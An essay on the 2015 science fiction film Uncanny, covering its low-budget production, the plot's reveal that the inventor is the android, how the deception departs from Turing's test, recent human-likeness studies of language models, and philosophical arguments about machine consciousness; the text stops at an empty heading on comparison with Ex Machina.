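# Uncanny (2015): Matthew Leutwyler's film about a journalist, an inventor and an android

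## How the film was made and what happens in it

Matthew Leutwyler directed the 2015 American science fiction film *Uncanny*, and Shahin Chandrasoma, a surgeon, wrote the screenplay. A technology journalist named Joy Andrews (Lucy Griffiths) spends a week in a closed laboratory with a reclusive inventor, David Kressen (Mark Webber), and Adam (David Clayton Rogers), the android that David has apparently built. Near the end, it turns out that David is the android and Adam is the man who built him.

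The story draws on two older ideas. One is the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to avoid the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to answer. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, then decides which is which. The human tries to help the questioner, while the machine tries to pass for human. The machine does well if questioners often guess wrong. Turing allowed only text so that voice, looks and touch wouldn't affect the judgment. The characters joke about the test, according to the review in Chlotrudis' *Uncanny*, and Bitel (2015), in *Wormholes that turned*, summed up the plot as "an elaborate Turing-style test". The film's version differs from Turing's because Joy is in the room with the inventor and the android.

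The title comes from the uncanny valley, an idea of the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori. Mori proposed that people grow more comfortable with a robot as it becomes more like a person, until it is almost but not quite right. Their comfort then drops sharply before rising again as the likeness approaches that of a healthy human being. On a graph of comfort against human likeness, the drop forms a valley. The reviewer for Starburst, the British science fiction magazine, read Adam as an attempt to get past the valley with a robot nobody could tell from a man, but Adam turns out to be human.

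### From a dinner to a twelve-day shoot

Leutwyler had been directing since *Road Kill* (1999), mostly on small budgets, and he wanted to make a science fiction thriller cheap enough that no investor could tell him how to cut it or whom to cast. As he explained in CrypticRock's *Interview*, the producer Sim Sarna thought of a friend from the University of Southern California, Chandrasoma, who had studied creative writing there before medical school. The three had dinner, and Chandrasoma pitched nine ideas. Leutwyler liked them all but thought each would cost about $100 million, so he asked for something with three people in one space. Two or three minutes later, Chandrasoma gave him the outline of *Uncanny*.

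Accounts of this anecdote differ slightly. In The Austin Chronicle's *The Future is Uncanny*, the introduction happens at a party and there are ten ideas, not nine. In each version, the limits came before the plot. The sealed laboratory, with its two residents and no visitors, began as a way to save money.

Leutwyler recalled in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Uncanny* that he also mentioned Mori's book *The Buddha in the Robot* at the dinner, and that Chandrasoma had already read and loved it. This convinced Leutwyler that they should work together. In the book, Mori writes as both a Buddhist and an engineer and argues that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to attain enlightenment. Some of these ideas seem to have carried over into the pair's late-night calls about the script, when they discussed questions such as what it means to be human and whether a robot could be religious.

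The calls were late because Chandrasoma, a urologist, operated during the day and had children at home. He wrote until two or three in the morning and finished the draft in about four weeks. Leutwyler told the critic Paul Risker that they shot pretty much that draft, including the dialogue, which was too specific for the actors to improvise. Chandrasoma also came to the set and helped the cast with the instruments and with pronouncing technical terms. He helped get the film finished, too, when Leutwyler developed a kidney stone during post-production. Three surgeons wanted to remove the whole kidney, but Chandrasoma operated and saved it.

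Leutwyler spent most of the casting period in Rwanda, where he runs an education charity, watching audition videos over a poor connection. He approached Webber himself, and Griffiths came through ordinary auditions. Adam was the hard role to fill until Rogers walked in one day. The actor had to be convincing as a machine on a first viewing and as a man pretending to be a machine on a second. Rainn Wilson, whom Leutwyler knew from earlier work, agreed to play the billionaire Simon Castle and shot his few scenes on a day off from the television comedy *The Office*.

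The film cost less than $200,000. Leutwyler told Risker that this was no budget at all, and that his idea of a low-budget film was one he had just produced in Texas for about a million dollars. A friend donated a downtown loft that looked like the 1930s, although both the director and the writer had imagined a futuristic setting. Leutwyler and his cinematographer, Ross Richardson, decided to embrace the loft's look. Leutwyler stood by the result but admitted that he would have chosen differently if he could.

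They shot the film in twelve days. There were no rehearsals beyond phone calls, the crew was tiny and much of it inexperienced, and the script, which was almost entirely conversation, depended on three actors. Leutwyler called the shoot brutal and said he would never work that way again. A couple of the scenes they had rushed were cut in the edit. About four months passed between the dinner and the last day of filming. He estimates that they shot in August 2012, which fits with *The Office* still being in production.

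Work then slowed down. The visual effects team, who were working for free, put a large paid project for Sony first, and *Uncanny* sat idle for around eight months. The recorded sound needed a lot of repair, and the people repairing it were also unpaid. The Film Catalogue's sales listing gives 2014 as the year of completion, so a film that took four months to conceive and shoot took well over a year to finish. In the meantime, Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, which has a very similar set-up, went into production and overtook it.

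*Uncanny* premiered at the Santa Barbara International Film Festival in January 2015. The festival line-up reproduced in *SBIFF 2015* (Lo, 2015) describes a reporter and a roboticist who begin a relationship while the roboticist's "perfect" artificial intelligence starts to behave alarmingly. The publicity thus repeated the lie that Joy is told. RLJ Entertainment released the film on DVD and video on demand on 3 November 2015. The film later gained a second title, *Android*, which appears on the March 2017 DVD and Blu-ray that Hill covered for an Australian site in *DVD Review*. The American disc runs 85 minutes, but festival reviews give the length as 87 or 91.

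### The week in Workspace 18

Simon Castle, the founder of Kestrel Computing, recruits gifted people and pays them to work in private on whatever they like. One of his sites is Workspace 18, a secure penthouse in New York. According to the story Joy hears, Castle recruited David as a teenager, straight from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David has lived in Workspace 18 for ten years with only the android he was building for company. Castle hardly enters the action and watches the laboratory on monitors from elsewhere.

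Joy is a reporter who trained in robotics, gave up research, and made enough money from a popular video game series that she doesn't need to work. According to Moria's *Uncanny (2015)*, David tells her that she got the assignment because of her unpublished robotics thesis. The invitation is for her alone. She may come every day for a week but may not bring in any electronic devices, so she takes notes with a pen and pad, according to Slice of SciFi. On a first viewing, this looks like ordinary corporate secrecy, but it also means that she leaves with no recording of anything she saw.

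When Joy arrives, David sends her to talk to his assistant, Adam, and tells her only afterwards that Adam is a machine. Joy is astonished, and she agrees to stay for the week and write her article. The trick also fools the audience, which helps the plot because a viewer who has just seen one character turn out to be an android is unlikely to look for another.

Captions mark the days, and David and Adam play chess every morning. David shows Joy the parts that supposedly went into Adam: lightweight replacement bones, synthetic skin and prosthetic eyes. He and Adam are also designing artificial stomachs, which Shaw, in *Uncanny*, noted have no purpose except to imitate human digestion. Leutwyler maintained that most of this hardware was close to real engineering, but conceded that in 2015 nobody could build the mind that went with it. David says he wants "to create the finest constructed illusion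 possible" (quoted by Bitel).

At first David is smug, patronises Joy and belittles Adam in front of her. Adam is shy and twitchy and avoids looking people in the eye, which looks like a flaw in his engineering. Over the following days David softens and starts to ask Joy about herself, including why she works when she is already rich. His company brings back the excitement she used to feel about robotics, and they have something like a first date.

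Adam takes this badly. The film calls what follows emergent behaviour, meaning conduct that nobody programmed into the machine, and one of its production companies is named Emergent Behavior. Adam becomes jealous and interrupts David and Joy's time together, sometimes spoiling it on purpose. Then he gives Joy a prototype artificial eye with a working camera inside, which he uses to watch her when she is undressed and believes she is alone. Joy finds out and tells David, who says not to worry too much, because Adam is only learning and adjusting to new stimuli. David does confront Adam, who apologises.

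Despite the apology, Adam tries to force a kiss on Joy. She fights him off, and David sends him to his room like a child. Adam reacts with a rage that shocks them both. At this stage, his behaviour still seems to be that of a malfunctioning machine. Den of Geek's *Uncanny review* compared his early behaviour to that of an infatuated and confused teenager and found it more disturbing as the film went on.

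Joy and David, meanwhile, have become lovers. They spend a night together, and nothing about it makes her suspect him.

Adam then attacks David and opens up his body, revealing machinery inside. The blog post *Movie Uncanny Reviewed and Explained* says that Adam removes David's central processing unit without hesitation and that Joy is there to see it. David was the android all week, and Adam, the awkward assistant with the wandering eyes, was the engineer. Adam's jealousy, which had looked like a malfunction, was a man's jealousy of his own creation. Leutwyler had openly described the situation to Risker, saying that a misfit builds a copy of himself that "fits better than he does". Anyone who reads that remark before seeing the film will assume the misfit is David.

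Castle is pleased with the result. The week of interviews was cover for an experiment, and Joy was its unwitting subject. Slice of SciFi reports that other robotics professionals had gone through the same thing before her. Castle wants to use the technology for national security work, and he tells Adam that he will next work for the US National Security Agency at another of the company's sites. He sees no reason for Adam to take a break first. In one of his last scenes, Adam looks at a photograph of Joy.

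A fabricated scandal destroys Joy's reputation, so her article will do Castle no harm. The scandal ends her career in journalism and any prospect of returning to robotics, which she had just come to love again. The film covers this quickly. A reviewer writing as Copernicus, who saw the film at its Santa Barbara premiere, complained in *Copernicus loves the sci-fi android film UNCANNY at SBIFF!* that a major character is disposed of off screen in a couple of lines of dialogue. He didn't name the character, to avoid spoilers, but the description fits only Joy. He raised the point with Leutwyler afterwards, but the answer did not persuade him.

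About thirty seconds into the credits, a final scene shows Joy looking at a positive pregnancy test. Taken at face value, it means she is pregnant by a machine, though viewers have also interpreted it in other ways.

Leutwyler told CrypticRock that people had either loved or hated the ending, so the filmmakers cut the scene with the pregnancy test and sold the film to its distributor without it. Just before he had to deliver the finished version, he changed his mind and put the scene in the credits, a compromise meant to keep it without annoying anyone. He called it a glimpse into the motives of David and Adam, and denied that it was there to set up a sequel. When people from the distributor later saw the film at a festival, the scene surprised them, apparently because they had always stopped watching when the credits started. The blogger behind *Movie Uncanny Reviewed and Explained* had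 also stopped at the credits, and had already published a long explanation of the ending when the first reader to comment pointed out the extra scene.

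## Who is being tested, and how the deception works

Joy believes she is in Workspace 18 to report on how convincing Adam is. She can discuss that openly, because David has told her that Adam is a machine. Castle wants to find out whether a woman who trained in robotics can spend a week with David and take him for a man. Nobody asks Joy for a verdict on David and she never gives one, so Castle has to infer it from her behaviour, which by the end of the week includes sleeping with David.

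### What the four characters know

Castle knows the most. He arranged the visit, he watches it on his monitors, and he knows which resident is the machine. Adam, who built David, also knows about the swap. It is unclear whether he volunteered to play the machine or Castle made him do it, and whether he knew beforehand what would happen to Joy.

David's role is the hardest to determine. Moria describes "man and machine agreeing to such subterfuge", which would make him a knowing liar. But in *Movie Uncanny Reviewed and Explained*, Taylor Holmes quotes a line of David's that could also come from a machine that thinks it is a man: "All my memories are here, I can't remember a time before this place." A recluse might say this loosely, but taken literally it conflicts with David's cover story, since a man who graduated from MIT at nineteen should remember being there. Slice of SciFi suggests that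 David may be as much a victim of the project as the people it used. But the same review also blames "David" for helping to ruin Joy, so it may use the name for the android in one place and the human inventor in another.

Joy knows that one of the two residents is a man and the other a machine, but she confuses which is which. She presumably learns that David is the machine when Adam opens him up. It is less clear whether anyone tells her that the week was an experiment, or tells her who arranged the scandal that ends her career.

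### How this departs from Turing's rules

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs Turing's rules from his papers. Turing introduced the game with a man pretending to be a woman, then asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Passing therefore depends on how often questioners are wrong over many games, compared with how often people fool each other. In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing imagined a jury instead of a single questioner. He said the jurors should sometimes get a real man, so that they didn't answer "machine" every time without thinking.

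Joy has the opposite bias. She doesn't know that she is judging David, and she starts out wrongly believing that he is human. In Turing's game the human contestant helps the questioner, but here the human, Adam, spends the week helping the machine by pretending to be one.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wrote that a man pretending to be the machine "would clearly make a very poor showing", because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. He raised this as a possible criticism of his own game, in which the machine imitates the man and never the reverse.

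Adam is easier to catch out than the man Turing imagined, because Turing's questioner cannot demand practical demonstrations, while Joy is in the room and could ask Adam to do a long multiplication. The morning chess games come close to such a test. One viewer who commented on Slice of SciFi's review began to suspect David partly because of the chess, then forgot about it while watching him with Joy.

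David's description of Adam protects the deception. An android meant to pass for human should make human mistakes, so Joy can attribute Adam's wrong answers to good engineering and his strange behaviour to unfinished engineering. Moria's reviewer complained that Adam develops "very un-machine-like obsessions" after little contact with Joy, and that without the robotics this would be a film about a woman dating a man whose roommate has poor social skills. After the reveal, the second complaint is a fair description of the week. Turing expected a human to be bad at imitating a machine, and Adam was, but David passed off his lapses as learning.

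People also mistake humans for machines when nobody is encouraging them to. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) analyses conversations from tests at Bletchley Park in June 2012 in which judges took hidden humans for machines, an error researchers call the confederate effect. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which judges decided that real people were human only 66% of the time. Those people wanted to seem human, whereas Adam wanted to seem like a machine and had a supposed inventor vouching for him. Turing's point about arithmetic still holds, but arithmetic need not come up in a week of conversation.

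### Why a decoy works better than a lie

Some invented numbers show how much the false introduction does. Suppose Joy knew only that one of the two residents was a machine, with even odds on each. Suppose also that something odd in David's manner is five times likelier in a machine than in a man. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

1:1 × 5 = 5:1, or a probability of 5/6, about 83%.

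Now suppose Joy has believed the introduction and puts the odds at 99 to 1 against David being the machine. The same oddness gives:

1:99 × 5 = 5:99, or a probability of 5/104, about 5%.

She has noticed exactly the same thing, and this time she has little reason to dwell on it.

A simple lie about David could do that much. Adam's performance adds to it, because if exactly one of the two is a machine, any evidence that it is Adam is also evidence that David is human. If Adam's twitching is also five times more likely in a machine, the two ratios cancel out, and the probability that David is the machine falls back to 1%.

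The protection has limits. Leaving aside Adam's twitching, if David shows three oddities, each five times likelier in a machine and independent of the others, the odds that he is the android rise to 125 to 99, or 56%, and Joy should think he probably is. Three slips in a week isn't many, so David also needs innocent explanations for them. His cover story supplies one, since a man who had spent ten years almost alone with a robot would be odd too. If that makes each slip only one and a half times likelier in a machine, the probability after three slips is about 3%.

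Designers of real chatbots have used the same kind of excuse. Eugene Goostman, a program whose promoters announced in 2014 that it had passed the Turing test, posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that this persona made the judges more forgiving of its limited conversation.

### What judges do in real tests

David's conversation is now the easiest part of the film to believe. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analyses 1,023 games in which 126 students and 158 online workers took turns as judge and hidden human. Judges exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet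 culture. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B managed 56% with the same persona. Without the persona, the two models fell to 36% and 38%, while ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%.

Jones and Bergen released these results in 2025. They then added a fifteen-minute version with 205 new participants, in which judges picked GPT-5 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%.

Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. David is smug and patronising when Joy arrives, and if she reasons as they did, his bad manners make him seem more human.

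Temtsin and colleagues object to time limits, which Turing's rules don't include. In their own experiment, judges could take as long as they wanted, and 36 of 37 correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine, after about fourteen minutes on average. In a matching set of games with a man pretending to be a woman, only 16 of 37 judges were right. However, GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and its instructions told it to answer in formal language. The length of a game also had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. The experiment shows that this model was easy to spot with this prompt, but it is much weaker evidence about how extra time would affect a better model's chances.

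Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, a language with relatively little training data. In a small sample of 36 games, each lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Many judges assumed that only a person would write colloquial Finnish. In the 23 exchanges where they relied on this assumption, they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Segersven and Henttonen concluded that even strong insider knowledge can mislead a judge whose ideas about AI are out of date. Joy could easily be such a judge, because she trained in robotics and then left the field.

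Joy's week in the same rooms as David is very different from even a hundred minutes of typing. She can hear his voice, watch him move and eat, and touch him, and she can check on Friday what he told her on Monday. Temtsin and colleagues describe a harder version of the test, the Total Turing Test, in which the machine needs a robot body, and they know of no current technology that could pass it. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, reserved its gold medal for passing the Total Turing Test and never awarded it.

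Joy does have one disadvantage that the volunteers didn't. Jones explained in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that his judges know one of the two parties is an AI and that their job is to find it. Joy thinks she has already found the AI. She also grows fond of David, which gives her a reason to excuse his slips. This may offset some of what she gains by being there in person, but nobody has run an experiment to measure how much.

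### Objections to the swap

The deception has a plausible purpose, although Moria's reviewer calls the film's whole structure absurd because the script never credibly explains what anyone gains from it. Castle wants the technology for national security work, where David would presumably have to pass as human among people who aren't looking for a machine. To test that, Castle needs a judge who isn't looking for one either. A robotics expert in a robotics laboratory will look, unless she thinks she already knows where the machine is. The swap also keeps the engineer close to his machine all week without Joy wondering why he is there.

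Still, Castle could have learned a good deal just by sending David to a party. The swap makes sense only if he wanted both an expert judge and to keep David in the building. According to Holmes, David leaves at one point without Castle's approval, so the second aim failed. The plan also depends on a lonely man staying calm while his own creation wins over the first woman either of them has got to know in a long time. The swap does have a benefit, then, but Moria is right that the film does little to establish it.

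The same reviewer asks how Joy could have slept with David and not noticed. The decoy doesn't help much here. A missing heartbeat might be a thousand times likelier in a machine than in a man (another invented number), and that alone would raise the probability that David is a machine from 1% to about 91%. His body therefore has to seem human in every respect that Joy might notice. The film prepares for this by showing the laboratory's skin, bones and artificial stomachs. Shaw credited David with understanding that illusion matters more to people than practicality. A viewer who has accepted a stomach built purely for show can probably accept the rest, but only as a premise, since the script doesn't explain it.

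Copernicus complained more mildly that some characters behave misleadingly early in the film, though he didn't say which ones. Shaw had the opposite worry, that some of the acting might give the plot away to observant viewers.

The Slice of SciFi reviewer liked the film but felt annoyed by it for a couple of weeks, and realised why only on a second viewing. The experiment tested how Joy could be seduced and how she reacted to sex. She agreed to that sex under false pretences, so in the reviewer's view her consent wasn't freely given and what happened was rape. The reviewer also finds something sinister in the early scene where David asks Joy, with what sounds like friendly curiosity, why she works when she is already rich. The question may hint that Castle's people chose her because she could lose her career and still live well. The reviewer wonders whether an earlier subject had been left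 with nothing, and whether David felt guilty about it.

The best defence of the film is that it doesn't approve of what Castle and Adam do to Joy. The reviewer partly concedes this, describing Joy's ruin as a quick way to show how evil the people in charge are. Bitel saw in the film a future in which "the very worst kind of masculine imperatives" drive technology. But this defends only Leutwyler and Chandrasoma, and the objection to how Castle and Adam treat Joy still stands.

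The deception of Joy goes beyond the pretence involved in all courtship. Leutwyler told CrypticRock that people put on a bit of an act even for those closest to them, and that this was a key part of the script. But somebody who lies about their job on a date is still a person on a real date, and Joy was wrong to think she was with a person or on a date. The real experiments also make a poor precedent for Castle. Temtsin and colleagues got written consent from everyone who took part, then brought the players together afterwards and told them whether the questioner had been right, whereas Joy gets a scandal instead.

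The earlier subjects also affect what Castle can conclude. Turing's measure was a rate, which one deceived journalist can't establish. If several robotics professionals had spent time with David and none had realized he was an android, Castle would have much better evidence than Joy alone provides. If some of them had noticed, Joy might be the first success.

### The pregnancy test

Moria's reviewer finds the credits scene as absurd as the swap. Holmes enjoyed it and, with help from readers, listed what it might mean. David could be the only machine, as the reveal suggests, or Adam could be, or both, or neither. Holmes added that Castle might also be a machine in any of these versions.

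If the reveal is true, David's body must have been able to store and deliver human sperm. Holmes credits Castle with working out how. Adam is the obvious donor, though this is an inference. It would fit Leutwyler's description of the scene as a glimpse into the motives of David and Adam, and his remark that it must be depressing to create an AI that is better than you are. Adam couldn't win Joy himself, but he could have a child with her through David, who did. That would make the deception considerably worse, because Joy didn't agree to have Adam's child either.

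Holmes also suggests that David was human and that Adam, the real robot, murdered him and made his body look like a machine's. The baby would then have a human father. But Adam would have had to fake the machinery inside David, and the theory goes against Leutwyler's remark about the misfit and his copy, since David is the one who fits in. The idea that neither man is a machine has the same problem with the machinery and less in its favor.

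Holmes prefers the theory that David and Adam are both machines built by Castle. Holmes argues that no human would take a job and then not leave the building for ten years. When Castle sends Adam to the next site without a break, he is treating him as either a slave or equipment. Adam takes David apart without hesitating, which Holmes reads as the end of a contest to find the better model. Adam's long look at Joy's photograph is supposed to be the final clue.

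Each of these has a simpler explanation. Castle treats everyone badly, so his treatment of Adam doesn't show that Adam is a machine. An engineer would know how to take apart a machine he had built, and a jealous man might well look at a photograph of the woman he wanted. Leutwyler also told CrypticRock that the AI is made in the image of a man who has spent almost his whole adult life in a workshop, which fits Adam but not Castle. The theory also doesn't explain the pregnancy, because if both men are machines, the sperm must have come from somebody else.

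## What the film suggests about machine consciousness

By the end of the week, David has convincingly passed for human, but Joy's false belief doesn't settle whether he ever felt anything. Emotional behaviour doesn't settle it either, since an actor can weep on stage without grief and a stoic with toothache can be in pain without showing it. Phenomenal consciousness means having felt experience, regardless of how one behaves or what others believe.

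The film and its coverage tend to conflate humanlike behavior with consciousness. The Austin Chronicle introduced David as the builder of the first "sentient and self-aware" artificial intelligence, but Joy can observe only how Adam behaves and how well he passes for human. *Probing for consciousness in machines* (2025) points out that Turing offered his test as a criterion of intelligence, not of consciousness, so passing it wouldn't show that Adam is conscious either.

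### The argument from Adam's jealousy

On a first viewing, Adam looks like a machine that has begun to feel. Copernicus described his jealousy as something he had never experienced before, and Holmes wondered whether the emergent behaviour meant that he was becoming self-aware. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody programmed Adam to be jealous.
2. Adam behaves jealously.
3. Emotional behaviour that nobody programmed is a sign of felt experience.
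4. So Adam is probably becoming conscious.

The film reveals that Adam is human, so this argument no longer applies to machines. Almost all of its other claims hold, since Adam really was jealous, nobody programmed him to be, and he was conscious all along.

Other details that reviewers noticed also look different after the reveal. Starburst found Adam less interesting than he might have been because being synthetic didn't seem to bother him, but Adam is human. The Chlotrudis reviewer thought the film was less about Turing's test than about something like the Voight-Kampff test from *Blade Runner*, which tries to identify a genuine emotional response. The same reviewer found Adam the warmer of the two, so judging by warmth would have correctly identified him as the human.

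The film no longer contains a machine that became jealous by itself, so it offers no example to support the idea that unprogrammed emotion is a sign of feeling. The idea still has some merit. If an engineer writes a program to print "I am jealous", the words reflect the engineer's decision. That explanation doesn't work for jealous behavior that nobody wanted, but others remain. A machine that learns by watching people could copy their jealousy, and a machine that had learned to keep someone's attention might get in a rival's way because doing so worked.

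Turing addressed a similar idea in 1950. Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the nineteenth century, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Some critics concluded that a machine could never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry and made a mistake. People who know all the facts about a machine don't automatically know everything that follows from them. By the same reasoning, an android's unexpected tantrum shows that its builder failed to predict it, which can happen whether or not the android feels anything.

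The opposite mistake is to treat an explanation of how a machine works as evidence that it doesn't feel. In Kneel Before Blog's *EIFF 2015* (2015), the central question is whether Adam is mimicking emotion or becoming sentient, and the film's long discussions of how he works are the case against sentience. But Chandrasoma could presumably have explained much of how a human body works, and that wouldn't have meant his patients felt any less.

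### What is left to say about David

David is the actual machine, so the evidence about machine consciousness has to come from him, though most viewers weren't watching him for signs of it. Kneel Before Blog called his dialogue "almost robotic", but he courts Joy successfully and, according to Den of Geek, begins to wonder what he has missed. He also says he can't remember a time before the laboratory.

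All of this is consistent with David merely performing. His job is to make a robotics expert take him for a man, and opening up to her is a good way to do that. Even when he wonders what he has missed, he says what we would expect of a recluse in a love story. Adam's jealousy was more convincing partly because it worked against what everyone in the laboratory was supposedly trying to do, whereas David's tenderness was what the experiment needed.

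Taken literally, David's line about his memories is a machine's accurate report about its own past. Such a report requires some access to what its memory contains, but a computer can report the date of its oldest file without minding that there is nothing earlier. Turing thought a machine could be the subject of its own thought in roughly this sense, for instance by predicting the effects of changes to its own structure. If David said the line with regret, it would suggest more than access to memory, but his builder would also have wanted him to imitate regret.

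The Slice of SciFi review suggests that David is himself a victim, perhaps a guilty one, which implies that he may have an inner life. On this reading, Castle and Adam use David as well as Joy, and Adam does something close to killing him when he takes out his processor. If David has no inner life, Adam is an engineer switching off his equipment. The review doesn't argue that David can feel, but anyone who finds his treatment cruel already assumes that he can be harmed.

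The best evidence for that view would be something David did for himself even though it hurt his assignment. Suppose a viewer starts by giving a 10% chance that David feels anything. If David would have courted Joy just as tenderly without feelings, the courtship doesn't change that figure. If he did something that a feeling android would be three times as likely to do as an unfeeling one, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% chance. Leaving the building without Castle's approval might qualify, unless he left to impress Joy, which would make it part of his assignment.

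### Acting, and the creator outdone

Leutwyler told CrypticRock that everyone puts on a bit of an act, which makes it harder to dismiss David because he is performing. Adam also performs all week, and he has strong feelings the whole time. Unlike with David, though, we know that Adam is conscious.

David is better than his creator, Adam, at fitting in with other people, but that requires no feelings. Leutwyler described David to Risker as Adam's only friend, which reveals more about Adam's feelings than about David's. Leutwyler also told CrypticRock that one theme of the film was whether AI is the next stage of human evolution. Whether such successors had experiences or only behaved as if they did would matter a great deal to that question, and David's social success can't show which is true.

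In *Uncanny (2015)*, Christian Sauvé objected to the way the film treats a lack of emotion as a mark of intellect. He found the film cold and stunted because two of its three leads show so little feeling. The reveal partly justifies this choice, because the stereotype helps hide that David is the android. An audience that expects geniuses to be cold won't wonder why he is. But Adam, the real genius, isn't at ease with people either, so the film keeps the stereotype. A lack of visible emotion is also a poor guide to consciousness, since someone who shows little emotion may feel a lot.

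### Turing's polite convention

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. He thought no mechanism could be charmed by sex or "be angry or depressed when it cannot get what it wants", and he called merely signalling such feelings an "easy contrivance". His list fits Adam's behaviour during the week fairly well, and his worry that a machine might only signal feelings applies to David.

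Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this argument leads to solipsism, the position that one can be certain only of one's own mind. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. In practice, people adopt what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking the writer of a sonnet why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. If a machine could keep giving sensible answers to questions like that, he doubted that Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance. Turing accepted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think it had to be solved before asking whether machines can think.

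The film shows how easily people drop the convention. Adam is human, but he gets no benefit from it because David has introduced him as a machine. Viewers spend an hour debating whether Adam has feelings, while assuming without evidence that David, the actual android, does.

Turing's reply is strong against someone who demands certainty, but weaker against someone who only wants good evidence. Other people's behaviour is one reason to believe they have experiences, but so is the fact that they have the same kind of brain and body as we do and came into the world the same way. A viewer can grow less sure about David when Adam opens him up without being a solipsist, because part of that evidence is now gone.

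Turing also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including falling in love, making someone fall in love with it, and enjoying strawberries and cream. David has made Joy fall for him, and with an artificial stomach he could presumably eat the strawberries too. But his behaviour doesn't reveal whether he could enjoy them or love her back.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without intelligence. Its programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's replies all make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After each further line from the judge, it finds the conversations that begin with the whole exchange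 so far and types the next line of one of them. Its replies are always sensible, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block compared it to someone who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Adam's morning games with David would look just as impressive if Adam were relaying moves from elsewhere. Block extended the argument from typed conversation to robots. If a robot's senses can register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle store a response to every possible sequence, and that robot could get through a week with Joy.

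Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if a judge had only ten things to say at each turn, fifty turns would produce 10⁵⁰ possible conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, because he was claiming that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputed this claim in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agreed that the machine lacks intelligence but argued that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner workings.

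Because the list would be so large, any real machine that could keep up with Joy for a week would have to work out its replies. Block accepted that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, so it matters whether David learned his charm or someone programmed it line by line. If he learned it, he deserves the credit for it rather than Adam, but he could deserve that credit without feeling anything.

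Behaviour is even less of a guarantee of feelings. Block pointed out that a perfect actor could pretend to be in pain, whereas it is hard to imagine a stupid person perfectly pretending to be clever. But he didn't think unfamiliar insides were enough to rule out a mind. If friendly Martians turned out to process information very differently from us, he wrote, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. The machinery inside David shows that he isn't biologically human, but on Block's view it matters how that machinery works, and nobody can learn that from watching Adam pull out a processor.

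### Looking inside

Today's language models make the problem of imitation much harder to avoid. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of jealousy, loneliness and love, so they can talk fluently about feelings whether or not they have any. People responded to far simpler programs in the 1960s. Block recalled that Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, had a secretary who asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. We should expect a system built to resemble a person to do so whether or not it has feelings.

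Some researchers therefore propose examining how a system is organised. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, derived indicators from neuroscientific theories of consciousness and checked existing AI systems for them. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to many specialised parts of the brain. An investigator could look for a similar arrangement in David's processor without asking him how he felt. Butlin and Long returned to the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), with the philosopher Jonathan Birch again among their co-authors. Each indicator is meant to raise or lower the probability that a system is conscious, and they set no threshold for deciding that it is.

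What the film suggests about machine consciousness depends on the theory of consciousness applied. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sorted the main theories by what consciousness depends on in each: outward behaviour, computation, a system's physical causal structure, the organisation of a living organism, or an organism's interaction with its surroundings. In their model, evidence about a system's finer organisation counts for more than its surface behaviour. Their probabilities that current language models are conscious ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories they favoured and how they read the evidence. They warned that this spread shows how much the assumptions matter and isn't a measured range.

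Unlike a chatbot, David has a body and moves around in the world, which should help the case that he is conscious under theories that emphasise an organism's surroundings. But his stomach only imitates digestion, so it wouldn't help under theories that require something like a living body that keeps itself going.

Joy is well placed to ask about machine consciousness, but she makes little progress. In *Uncanny (2015)*, a review for the site Qwipster, Vince Leo complained that she seems more interested in falling in love than in the specifications and inner workings of the android she has come to write about. Even if she had asked more, her questions would have been about Adam, and David could have invented the answers.

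Even an honest look inside David might not show whether he is conscious. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (2026) notes that researchers have no machines already known to be conscious or not on which to test the indicators, so they have to borrow them from work on humans and other animals. If Adam showed Joy a global workspace in David's processor, she would know that David had something that may accompany consciousness in people, but she would still need a reason to think it also does so in an android.

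## Comparison with Ex Machina and critical reception

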